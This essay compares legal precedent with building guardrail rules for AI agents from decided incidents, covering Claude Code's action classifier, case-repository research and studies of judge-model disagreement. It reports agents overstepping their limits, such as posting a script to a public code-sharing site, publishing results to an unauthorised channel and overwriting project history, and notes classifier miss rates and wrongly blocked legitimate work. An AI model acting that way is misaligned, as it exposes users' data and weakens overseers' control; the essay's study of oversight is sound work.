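# Building AI Oversight Rules Case by Case from Decided Incidents

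## What it means to build oversight rules from decided incidents

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that runs commands, edits files and sends messages on its own to complete tasks. Companies often give an agent a guardrail, which is software that checks an action before the agent carries it out. The guardrail applies oversight rules, which set out whether an action is allowed, refused or sent to a human. A company can write those rules in advance from general principles. It can also wait until something goes wrong, have someone judge what should have happened, and use that judgment as the rule for similar cases later.

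Judges have long built rules from decided cases. In England and the United States, court decisions rather than statutes created the basic law of contracts, trusts and civil wrongs. Caputo (2025) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judging and AI alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human values) share a structure, since both use written language and past examples to shape how a powerful decision-maker will act in situations nobody foresaw. Whether or not the parallel is complete, lawyers have long argued about what a decided case requires of later judges, and their vocabulary for this is more exact than any that engineers have produced.

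An incident is an action by an AI system that caused harm or broke a restriction. A wrong refusal, where a guardrail blocked legitimate work, also counts. An incident becomes an adjudicated incident once a person, a panel or another system has ruled on what should have happened, ideally giving a reason.

### One incident, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a coding agent wrote a command that would share a script for debugging by posting it to GitHub Gist, a code-sharing service.

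Someone then has to notice the incident, or it can't be ruled on and no rule can come from it. Anthropic collected its real examples of overstepping agents from sessions where an employee refused the action on the spot or somebody flagged it afterwards. Incidents can also go unnoticed for months. In August 2026, Anthropic found a cybersecurity incident from January in a set of records that its earlier automated search had missed, and it then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

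In the script case, Anthropic ruled that a guardrail should block the command as data exfiltration, which means moving data somewhere it should not go. The stated reason was that the user might consider the script confidential and unfit for the public, so the ruling does not depend on whether the script was actually confidential.

A rule about one script and one website would be nearly useless, so the next step is to generalise, which is where most of the difficulty lies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes with more than twenty default rules on what to block. One forbids sending internal data outside, and another forbids sending data to a service the user never specified. Either would have stopped the Gist command, so we can't tell from the incident alone which of the two it supports. The rules give different results in other cases. An agent that uploads a list of public holidays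 to a website of its own choosing breaks only the second rule, while one that sends an internal file to an outside service the user named breaks only the first.

Software can also generalise from an incident to a rule. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which the agent itself drafts a new guardrail rule after an incident. In the paper's example, a sensitive file is copied into an unprotected directory, and the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user-level folders. Because the rule does not depend on whether a file is sensitive, it blocks harmless copies and misses sensitive files stored outside system directories.

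Last, the guardrail applies the rule to later actions. Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit its own project without further checks. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that compares the action with the block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. Anthropic built it partly because people were approving 93% of the agent's requests and had stopped paying close attention. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, and it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier has reviewed new sessions on several subscription plans by default since 14 August 2026, so a badly written rule now affects many people's work.

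A ruling can lead to tests and monitoring as well as rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack but published them on GitHub. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned this and similar failures into tests, and added a monitor that watches a whole session before restoring limited access.

### The vocabulary of precedent

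A precedent is a past decision that someone uses to decide a later, similar case. Most court cases never become precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that the parties usually agree on the law and dispute the facts, and that only a decision that settles a disputed point of law guides later courts. Incident logs are probably similar. If an agent deletes a file the user told it to keep, the rule was already clear, so the entry adds little to the guardrail.

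Stare decisis is the doctrine that courts should follow past decisions. In its strong common-law form, it covers even decisions that the later court believes are wrong. Lower courts are strictly bound by the decisions of higher courts. In the case that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Oil Co. v. Khan* (1997), a supplier had in effect capped a petrol station's prices. The federal appeals court applied a 1968 Supreme Court ruling that made such caps automatically illegal, even though it called that ruling "unsound when decided". The doctrine is looser within a single court. The Supreme Court normally follows its own decisions but can overrule them.

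Overruling a precedent means declaring that it was wrong or no longer binds. The Supreme Court overruled the 1968 decision after 29 years, when the petrol station case reached it. The appeals court had read the same arguments against the decision but had no power to overrule it and could only criticize it.

The ratio decidendi is the reason or rule on which a decision rests. It is the only part of a judgment that binds later courts, and it can be hard to identify. In a well-known British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The rule could equally be about drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The Gist ruling raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

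Distinguishing means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a way that matters. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court orders the recipient, who paid nothing, to return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let that recipient keep the property, but its narrower ruling must still require the first recipient to return it. A lower court may distinguish a higher court's decision, though it may not overrule it.

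### A guardrail that decides whether to send a file

Real incidents have too many details to reason about cleanly, so a small artificial case helps. In this one, a guardrail has to decide whether an agent may send a file to someone, based on four features of the request.

| Letter | Feature of the request | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| C | The data are confidential | Refusal |
| X | The recipient is outside the organisation | Refusal |
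| D | The recipient has signed a confidentiality agreement | Permission |
| A | A manager has approved | Permission |

A factor is a feature that always favours the same outcome, though other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose an agent wants to send a customer list to a supplier. The list is confidential (factor C) and the supplier is external (factor X). Nobody has signed an agreement, and no manager has approved the transfer. A reviewer refuses the request. The record of this case lists factors C and X, the outcome "refuse" and perhaps the reviewer's reason. A case base is a stored set of such records.

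Somebody has to decide whether each lettered factor is present, and real guardrails often go wrong at this step. To decide whether X is present, the guardrail needs a boundary between inside and outside. By default, Claude Code trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, and users have to add anything else they regard as theirs.

Approval is even harder. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger but was wrong about the user's consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases it applied precedent badly, treating the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one. In the file-sending example, A therefore means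 that a manager approved this file for this recipient, so approval of last Tuesday's file does not count.

### Generalisation and consistency

A committee could rule on all sixteen combinations of four factors, but twenty factors have more than a million combinations. Any real case base leaves nearly all combinations undecided, so the guardrail must apply existing rulings to requests that nobody has ruled on. The question of generalisation is whether a ruling covers the right new cases.

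Suppose the refused request for the customer list, which had facts C and X, comes back with a new fact, D: the supplier has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the reviewer refused the first request because outsiders must never get confidential data, the guardrail should refuse again. If the reviewer refused because the supplier had no duty to keep the list secret, that objection no longer applies and the file can probably be sent. The recorded facts and outcome of the first request are the same in either case, so without a stated reason the guardrail would be guessing. Even a stated reason can leave unclear which later cases it covers, as the judgment on the snail did.

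The rulings also need to stay consistent with one another as they accumulate. If two reviewers decide the same combination in opposite ways, a simple search of the records would find the conflict. Conflicts between reasons are harder to spot. For example, one reviewer might refuse a request with C, X and D on the ground that a signed agreement does not make up for the data being confidential. Another might permit a request with C, D and A, where the recipient is a contractor inside the organisation, on the ground that a signed agreement is enough even for confidential data. No combination has received two different answers, but if a request arrives with only C and D, the first reviewer's reason would lead to refusal and the second's to permission.

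*AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that learns guardrail rules from coding agents' faulty runs, and it treats reconciling those rules as a separate task from writing them. The system merges two rules only if both govern the same choice, apply in equivalent circumstances and prescribe the same alternative action. When a general rule absorbs a specific one, the system keeps the specific rule's exceptions. If two rules prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action, the system keeps them separate or refines the conditions under which each applies. That should work well if the two situations differed in a way the rules had left out. It cannot help much if two reviewers weighed the same considerations differently, because there is no missing condition to find and someone with authority has to choose.

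Rules can do well on one question and badly on the other. A guardrail that refuses every file is perfectly consistent, but it blocks most of the organisation's work. A large set of rulings, each limited to its exact facts, may contain no contradictions and still not cover the next request. Broader rules cover more requests, but they also overlap more, so they are more likely to conflict.

A body of rules can drift, meaning that what it permits changes without anyone having decided on the change. Old cases may contradict each other. Once the case base supports both answers for C and D, the outcome may depend on which old case the guardrail happens to retrieve. Someone may also record a decision too broadly. If they record the refusal of the customer list as "do not send files outside the organisation", the guardrail starts to block press releases, even though X is the only reason to refuse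 them. Small exceptions can also add up. A reviewer lets a confidential file go to a supplier who has signed an agreement, then to one who has promised to sign, then to one whose parent company signed something similar two years ago. Each exception is a small step with a decent argument behind it, but by the end the original refusal stops almost nothing. Any of these problems may cause the guardrail to get wrong a case that it used to get right, which software engineers call a regression.

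Courts know the last of these routes well. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress could stop presidents from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Over the years, the Court refused to extend the decision beyond its specific facts and described the commission's duties in ways that undermined the original reasoning, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*. But the precedent still stood, so when President Trump fired the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, a federal judge cited it in reinstating her and an appeals court upheld the order, the ABA Journal reported. The justices overruled it only in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), where they said later decisions had already overturned most of it in effect. They had made each narrowing on purpose, but nobody ruled on the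 combined effect until 2026, and lower courts meanwhile kept applying the original rule.

There are four main views on how a decided incident should affect later ones. The first is that oversight rules should grow out of cases, with each ruling adding to them. The second is that general rules should come first, and that incidents should mostly show where to apply or amend them. The third is that past cases supply arguments for refusal and for permission but do not settle the answer. The fourth is that a decision ranks the reasons present in its case, and that later decisions have to respect the ranking.

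## The view that oversight rules should grow out of cases

People who hold this view start from the observation that a general principle doesn't settle how it applies. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this with a town rule that bans vehicles from the park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is harder to say whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, pushchairs or an ambulance coming for someone with a heart attack. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), a short paper that applies legal theory to AI, points out that adding definitions doesn't solve the problem, because each definition has its own exceptions and needs interpreting too. Similarly, a guardrail that forbids sending "confidential" data doesn't settle whether that includes a price list that half the industry has already seen.

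Hart thought that a rule has a settled core of meaning and an uncertain edge. At the edge, a judge has to choose with the rule's purpose in mind, and each choice becomes a precedent that narrows the next one. But Hart still thought that the rule came first and the cases filled it in. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein went further and argued that decided cases guide judges more than the rule does.

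### Agreeing on a case without agreeing on why

In essays from the 1990s, Sunstein describes "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on an outcome and a narrow reason for it but leave the deeper justification open. He thinks people with different values can rarely agree on a general theory but can live together without one.

AI developers have already faced this kind of disagreement. Anthropic asked about a thousand people to help write principles for its models. Caputo recounts that they split into two camps over whether AI should put the common good above individual preferences. Only the majority's principles went into the resulting document.

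In the file-sending example, two reviewers might both refuse to send the customer list to the supplier, one because customers have a right to privacy and the other because a competitor might get hold of the list. Both can accept the rule "don't send confidential data to an outsider who has no duty to keep it secret", so the guardrail gets a usable rule without a debate about privacy. But if the supplier signs a confidentiality agreement, only the second reviewer is satisfied, and the disagreement returns. Sunstein would probably say that the reviewers were right to put off the argument until a case required it. That works in a court because a judge is present when the hard case arrives, but a guardrail may meet one when no reviewer is available.

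Sunstein also saw a problem with analogy itself. "Everything is similar in infinite ways to everything else", he wrote, so anyone comparing cases needs some idea of which similarities matter, and that idea can't come from the cases alone. He first answered that firm judgments about particular cases deserve priority over grand principles, and that narrow principles become reliable as people test them against one another. By 2001 Sunstein, the best-known advocate of reasoning from cases, had conceded that choosing between analogies also requires some broader principle.

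Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948) shows how a rule can form this way over decades. In 1852 New York's highest court held a seller of mislabelled poison liable to a woman who had not bought it from him, reasoning that poison is dangerous in itself. Later judges added a badly built scaffold and a coffee urn to the class of dangerous things, but excluded a flywheel and a steam boiler that had exploded. In 1916 the court heard a case about a car with a defective wheel, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo extended the class to anything that endangers life if its maker is careless. Levi concluded that judges build a legal concept by comparing cases, use it while it sorts them sensibly, and abandon it when it stops doing so. (The philosopher John Horty has formalized this piecemeal growth, in work that belongs with the view that decisions rank reasons.) The final rule was a good one,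 but it took 64 years to reach, and courts classified products inconsistently in the meantime.

### Precedent and training data

Caputo applies these ideas to AI, comparing the way a language model extends patterns in its training data to new requests with the way a judge extends patterns in past decisions to new disputes. When the patterns support several answers, a judge draws on values such as fairness, while developers use fine-tuning, a second round of training, to steer the model towards the answers they want. Caputo compares fine-tuning to the few precedents that bear directly on a case.

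The parallel with courts is loose in a way that matters for oversight. A judge can name the precedent she followed, and the losing side can argue that she misread it, but usually nobody can say which training text led a model to its answer. A guardrail that looks up stored rulings before it decides is much closer to a court than a trained model is.

Caputo takes from Hart the idea that applying a rule fills in its meaning. He also draws on Ronald Dworkin, a critic of Hart who thought law needed moral principles. Dworkin's ideal judge first discards any reading of the law that doesn't fit the important past decisions, then picks the remaining reading that shows the law in its best moral light. Dworkin wanted higher-order principles for resolving conflicts between values. For example, majority opinion should normally prevail, but it should carry much less weight where basic rights are at stake.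 Caputo recommends that AI developers rank their principles in a similar way.

He then asks what decided cases would add to the two main ways of training a model's values. In preference training, human raters compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This helps when nobody can define the goal exactly, as with "helpful", but it is too expensive to extend to every new situation, and the raters' reasons are hard to recover from their choices. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a second model compares the answers using a written list of principles. This takes less human effort and lets outsiders read the principles, but the model still has to interpret words like "fair". Anthropic's researchers found that a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, worked surprisingly well, but they warned that it leaves the interpretation to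 the AI.

Caputo argues that a set of decided cases would give such words meanings that developers had chosen and could inspect, which should make the model's behaviour in new cases easier to predict. He reports no experiment testing this prediction, and when he wrote, nobody had trained a model on such a set. He favours a mixture in which people choose principles and then rule on cases to show what they mean by them.

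### The Case Repositories proposal

The fullest early plan for growing oversight rules out of cases is *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by a University of Washington team with funding from OpenAI. The paper works through the example of people who ask a chatbot for legal advice.

They began by collecting 33 questions, which they called seed cases, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and runs advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

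In August 2023 the team showed the seed cases to 20 legal experts in six online workshops. The experts chose among five kinds of reply: a warning that the question broke the rules, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer citing the law, or a follow-up question. They then explained which facts affected their choice. For the game company, these included whether children played the games, where the company operated and what data it collected. The team called such facts dimensions. Unlike a factor, a dimension doesn't always favour the same outcome.

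GPT-4 then varied the seed cases one dimension at a time. It produced one version in which the game company's advertisers collected no data, another in which they collected data separately, and a third in which they shared it with the company. A reviewer could use the same technique on the Gist incident, ruling on one version in which the user had named the website and another in which the agent chose the website but the file was harmless. The two answers would show which of Claude Code's two rules the original ruling supports.

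Changing one detail of a case to test its effect only works if everything else stays the same, and in the published example it didn't. The owner's original question was an open one about legal strategy, but GPT-4's versions ask about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent. If people judged a new version differently from the original, the advertisers might not be the reason. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* also raises the doubt that a language model tends towards the typical meaning of a word, and so may write too few of the borderline cases where a ruling would be most useful.

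In the next step, members of the public would rate each reply for how appropriate it was and how likely it was to harm them or others, and they could correct badly written cases. Feng and colleagues describe this task in detail but report no ratings, and they were still working out how many judgments would be enough. They only proposed the last step, in which a model consults the finished repository before answering a new question. The 2023 work showed that experts can name the facts that matter to them and that GPT-4 can turn those facts into new cases, but it did not test whether the resulting precedents guide a model well.

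The seed cases were questions, not incidents in which someone had been harmed. This is partly an advantage for oversight rules, since reported incidents are a skewed sample and invented variants can cover what nobody has reported. Caputo, who later began working with the team, objects instead that experts choose the dimensions at the start, so a concern none of them shares never becomes a case. The repository also doesn't show how a model will extend the rulings to situations the variants don't cover.

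### Later tests by the same group

Two members of the team, Chen and Zhang (2023), tested precedents against written rules in *Case Law Grounding*. The tasks were deciding whether to remove comments from three Reddit communities and rating how toxic posts would seem to two groups of people. For each new case, software retrieved the 15 past cases with the most similar text. A participant or a language model then marked which of them applied, and the outcomes of those cases determined the decision.

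In four of the five groups, deciding by precedent matched the group's own recorded decisions more often than following written guidelines did. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. The exception was a forum where users ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Chen and Zhang suspect that its tolerant moderation left less for precedents to clarify.

The human participants also gave a free verdict after reading the same past cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people using written rules, so the precedents apparently helped only when they determined the outcome. The tolerant forum was again an exception, with free verdicts 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on the rules. The researchers did not try free verdicts with language models.

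These large effects are the best evidence for this view. But the researchers drew the old and new cases at random from the same collections, so the new cases were of a familiar kind. An agent that finds an unusual way to leak a file would be a harder test. The written guidelines were also the ones already in use, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

Other work by the group used cases to write rules. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 68 students in two university courses to draft rules on using AI for coursework. One group in each course voted on cases while drafting, and the other did not. In one drafting session, a student proposed allowing AI for brainstorming as long as the ideas ultimately came from students. Another student posted a case that this rule seemed to forbid but most of the group wanted to allow. The software flagged the mismatch, and a third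 student rewrote the rule.

| | Rules proposed | Rules with majority support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, with cases | 19 | 14 | 74% |
| Course 1, without | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| Course 2, with cases | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Course 2, without | 19 | 7 | 37% |

The percentages slightly overstate the method's advantage. In the second course, the two groups ended up with almost the same number of supported rules, and the main difference was that the group without cases proposed more rules that failed. Even so, Sunstein would expect this result, because discussing cases helped people find rules that others could accept. The second instructor found the case-based rules more nuanced but repetitive, and both instructors had to combine the students' rules into a finished policy. An organisation that turns every incident into a rule will also need someone to combine those rules.

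In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) moved further towards written rules by having 22 experts in mental health and law draft policies for a chatbot and try each draft on realistic scenarios as they wrote. The experts came up with more new ideas than with a simpler tool, including more specific guidance on when the chatbot should defer to a human expert. The scenarios mostly served to test the rules. *Policy Maps* (2024), a paper on tools for writing such policies, explains why testing is necessary. A designer may want to restrict requests for medical advice and find that the model restricts every question about medicine. A ruling on a case can fail in the same way if nobody checks how the model interprets it.

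### Why follow an earlier decision at all?

Lawyers give several reasons for following precedent, and some apply to guardrails better than others. One is that similar cases should be treated alike. If two employees ask an agent to send the same file to the same supplier, and the guardrail allows only one request, the other employee has a fair complaint. Language models can also respond differently to small changes in wording, so a stored ruling helps the guardrail treat similar requests consistently. But a guardrail also repeats bad rulings, and may do so in thousands of sessions before anyone notices, which weakens the case for following rulings that reviewers have come to think wrong.

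Another reason is predictability. People sign contracts and make plans assuming that courts will decide as they did before. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight also benefits from knowing what the guardrail will block, though the same knowledge helps an attacker work out what it will let through.

The third reason is that precedent saves effort. Cardozo wrote in 1921 that judges could hardly cope if every past decision were open to challenge in every case. Precedent saves human reviewers of AI incidents time in the same way, since they don't have to argue about the customer list twice. But the software may have to do more work. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, the language model used a separate query to assess each of the 15 retrieved cases, but needed only one query when it was given written guidelines.

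### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a working example outside the courts. It is a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It published its first rulings in January 2021. Under its charter, earlier decisions have "precedential value", and the Board is to treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar. This duty is weaker than a lower court's duty to follow a higher court.

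Under the Oversight Board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on the post in question unless that would break the law. Its obligations for other posts are much weaker. If the company finds identical content in a parallel context, it considers whether applying the ruling there is technically and operationally feasible. The Board can recommend wider policy changes, which Meta must consider but can reject.

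A ruling can still lead to a general rule. In May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected to making it indefinite, because the company's published rules included no such penalty. A month later, Facebook set the suspension at two years and published a scale of penalties for public figures during civil unrest. But when Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech on its own initiative in January 2025, the Board could only criticise the haste afterwards. The Board's cases have changed policy only where Meta agreed. Much of the evidence about how well Meta has carried out the Board's recommendations comes from Meta and the Board.

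### Who does the judging

One objection is that precedent works because of the judges who set it. They have years of training, hear both sides, publish their reasons and face appeals. Rulings on an agent's mistakes may come from an engineer with forty more incidents to review, and sometimes they come from another model.

Legal training is probably the least serious of these worries. Chen and Zhang's participants were Reddit users and paid online workers, and they still applied precedents well. But they were applying existing decisions. Making a sound new one takes knowledge of the subject, so a security specialist would judge the Gist incident better than most lawyers.

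Accountability is harder to replace. Caputo points out that when a court misreads a statute, Congress can correct it with a new law. He wants similar public oversight of how models extend decided cases. Inside a company, this would at least mean that someone outside the guardrail team could overturn a ruling, and that a user whose work the guardrail wrongly blocked could appeal. Even then, only some of the people affected would be heard, because a customer whose data an agent leaked, for example, may never learn that there was a decision to challenge.

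Another answer is to borrow decisions from real judges. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that AI systems should learn from existing statutes and case law, because courts have spent centuries on problems such as whether someone acting for another person had the authority to do so. Claude Code's classifier often goes wrong on this question of consent. Boeglin expects critics to object that the law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and made for humans. For guardrails, the law's gaps are likely to be the main difficulty. Courts have said a lot about what an employee may do in an employer's name, but much less about whether "clean up this change" lets a coding agent overwrite a project's history, so someone at the company will often have to make the first ruling.

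## The view that general rules should come first

If someone at the company has to make the first ruling anyway, they could make it before anything goes wrong and write it as a general rule. People who prefer this approach still want to learn from incidents, but they think someone should do so by changing a written rule, which the guardrail should then apply without referring to the incident.

### A precedent as a rule

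The American legal scholars Alexander and Sherwin apply this view even to judges, who make their rules while deciding cases. In *Judges as Rulemakers* (2004), they accept that a judge who reasoned perfectly would give an earlier opinion only as much weight as its arguments deserved. Real judges make mistakes, and Alexander and Sherwin argue that judges will make fewer if they treat the rules in earlier decisions as binding.

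A second essay with the same title, by Sherwin (2006) alone, describes the procedure. The judge reads the earlier opinions, works out what rule the earlier court intended, and checks whether the new case falls within its terms. If it does, the judge follows the rule, regardless of how similar the facts of the two cases are. Alexander named this the rule model. Other writers also use that name for looser theories, so *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, a paper on computer models of precedent, calls Alexander's version the strict rule model.

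The model is hardest to accept when a rule seems to give the wrong answer in a case it covers. Suppose a guardrail's rule gets 20 of every 1,000 requests wrong, while reviewers who judged each request on its merits would get 50 wrong. Each of the 20 will look like an obvious mistake to the reviewer who sees it, and an exception will seem harmless. But reviewers who make an exception whenever the rule seems wrong are back to judging each request on its merits, with 50 errors. The rule produces fewer errors only if reviewers follow it even when they disagree with it. With a bad enough rule or good enough reviewers, judging each request on its merits would produce fewer errors.

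In *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength* (2011), Alexander compared three models of precedent and concluded that only one is coherent and constrains judges. He thought that no algorithm could determine when to overrule a precedent, and treated that question as part of the wider puzzle of whether it is rational to follow rules.

### How distinguishing can empty a rule

On the strict model, a court that distinguishes a case the rule covers has changed the rule by adding a condition, even if it says the old rule still stands. Alexander thinks only a court with the power to overrule should do that.

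The file-sending example shows why he worries. After refusing to send the customer list, the reviewer writes the rule "refuse if the data are confidential and the recipient is external". This rule covers four of the sixteen possible combinations of factors. In the next request, the supplier has signed a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer distinguishes this case by adding an exception, and the rule now covers two combinations. A manager has approved the request after that, so the reviewer adds another exception, and the rule covers only the original combination, C and X alone.

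The rule can shrink further, because real requests have facts that the table leaves out. One supplier may have worked with the company for ten years, and another may need the file by noon. Every new request differs from the first in some way, so a reviewer who is free to distinguish cases can always find a difference. The rule can narrow until it stops only one customer list from going to one supplier.

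The usual limits on distinguishing don't prevent this, because every exception above keeps the conditions in the earlier rule and still refuses the original request. Defenders of the strict model add that a judge can reword almost any change so that it stays within those limits. (Those who think a decision ranks the reasons in its case propose a tighter limit.)

The strict model describes courts poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that judgments rarely state their own ratio, and that when they do, the exact wording doesn't bind later courts. Lawyers also don't usually think of distinguishing as a change in the law, which is a problem for anyone who claims it is one, though Alexander and Sherwin are mainly recommending how judges should behave.

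These objections are weaker for guardrails. A company can write down each rule's exact wording, and it has no centuries-old practice of distinguishing earlier cases to preserve. It could require the reviewer either to refuse the second request or to propose a new rule for everyone, such as "confidential data may go to an outsider who has signed an agreement". Colleagues could test the new rule on old requests before adopting it.

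### Bentham's complaint

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had a different objection to judge-made law. In 1792 he compared it to the way a man trains a dog: "you wait till he does it and then beat him." People learn the rule when a court applies it to something they have already done. When a court overrules a precedent, the new ruling normally applies to past conduct too. Bentham wanted a written code that people could read in advance and that would change only by an open procedure.

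With AI agents, the unfairness falls instead on the people harmed before a rule exists. Developers can correct an agent after an incident without wronging anyone, but the correction doesn't undo the harm to a customer whose data the agent leaked. The same agent may also be running in thousands of sessions, so it could repeat the mistake many times before a reviewer rules on the first one.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. If a guardrail wrongly blocks a file, the user can complain and send it an hour later. If an agent edits a document badly, the user can usually restore the old version. Waiting for incidents does little harm in such cases, and people may learn from them which rules they need. But nobody can recall a leaked customer list or restore data after an agent deletes the only backup. Bentham's complaint is strongest here, because any ruling comes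 too late to help the people in the case.

Supporters of case-by-case rules have two partial answers. Reviewers can rule on invented cases, as Case Repositories proposed, so that nobody has to be harmed first. A guardrail can also pause an unfamiliar action until a human has ruled on it. But it can't pause everything, so someone has to decide in advance which kinds of action, such as deletions and outside transfers, should wait for a human, and that decision is a general rule.

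### Written constitutions for AI models

AI developers already write codes of this kind for whole models. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023, a list of short principles that drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer one that explains the reasons for its guidance. The new constitution relies mostly on the model's judgment, because Anthropic argues that rigid rules work badly in situations their writers didn't foresee. It still has a few absolute prohibitions, including one against helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

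OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company first published in 2024 and has revised several times. It ranks OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. It also includes sample conversations with good and bad replies, which serve as decided cases alongside the written rules.

These documents answer part of Bentham's complaint, because users and critics can read them before anything goes wrong. But two readers might still apply them differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on the principles from 2023.

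They first compare Anthropic's Constitutional AI with the American legal system. Writing the principles corresponds to legislation. A model then criticises draft answers, or chooses between two answers, in light of a randomly selected principle, much as a judge applies a law to facts. Finally, developers train the model on the results, which corresponds loosely to enforcement. Any inconsistency in how the model interprets the principles therefore ends up in its training. He and his colleagues think researchers have concentrated on the last stage and neglected the other two.

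Legal systems have ways of controlling ambiguity at both of those earlier stages. Agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations, and legislatures leave records of what they meant. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone, or disregard a provision where applying it would be absurd. When laws conflict, some take priority over others. Judges can also use canons, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts, and they can look to earlier decisions about what a text means.

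He and colleagues found few equivalents in AI training. One principle in use required the model to choose the answer "less risky for humanity in the long run", which could conflict with another principle about respecting people's independence. Members of the public who helped draft principles for Anthropic proposed that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, but also that developers should not train it on diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out many such conflicts, but some remained.

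### How far judges disagree

To measure the problem, He and colleagues turned 56 of the 2023 principles into plain requirements, such as "your response must minimise long-term risks for humanity". They then had five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge whether chatbot responses in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, complied with each requirement.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five judges disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equality and protection from discrimination and the other on wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them.

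These figures sound worse than they are, because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. Five judges who each independently departed from the common view 13% of the time would also fail to agree on half of the conversations. To reach 85%, though, each would have to depart about a third of the time, which would be alarming in a guardrail.

The judging models also differed in how they interpreted the rules. The researchers asked each model to read a rule narrowly, sticking to its text, and then broadly, following its purpose. Where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the verdict the model gave when it wasn't told how to read the rule. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but most of them narrowly read a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions. A developer who changes the judging model may therefore change what the rules require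 without changing their text.

The study has limits as evidence about oversight. The judges were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may agree more often. The conversations were ordinary chats, while a guardrail has to judge actions such as deleting files. Many of the principles are far vaguer than the rules a security team would write.

### Telling judges how to read

The first remedy was to give all five judges the same instructions for interpreting a rule. He and his colleagues wrote twelve such instructions. Two were the narrow and broad readings, and ten came from more specific canons that lawyers use. They tested each on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules on which the judges had disagreed most.

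They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges say that a response complies and the rest say it doesn't, the disagreement is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This is 0 when the judges all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, one dissenter gives about 0.72.

Of the thirteen conditions, the one without instructions produced the most or nearly the most disagreement among the judges for every rule. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The researchers picked these five rules because the judges disagreed on them so much, so instructions may do less for other rules.

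Somebody also has to choose the instruction, because narrow and broad readings can each make the judges more consistent but lead them to opposite verdicts. In the file-sending example, one reviewer might read "external" narrowly, as anyone without a company email address, and another by its purpose, as anyone the company doesn't control. Telling every guardrail to read narrowly would make them agree that a contractor with a company address isn't external, but it wouldn't show that the contractor should have the file.

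### Rewriting the rules

The second remedy was to rewrite the rules themselves. This time He and colleagues simulated twelve readers by giving one judging model each of the twelve instructions in turn. They chose the five rules on which these readers disagreed most and collected conversations on which at least four of the twelve dissented.

A smaller model then proposed new wordings. In one version, the researchers gave it three of the difficult conversations and had it write ten candidates per round. They kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping once the gains became very small. In the other version, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among the readers and for staying close to the original text.

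The table gives shortened versions of the best rewrites and the average disagreement on 5,000 conversations that the rewriting had not used.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
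| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
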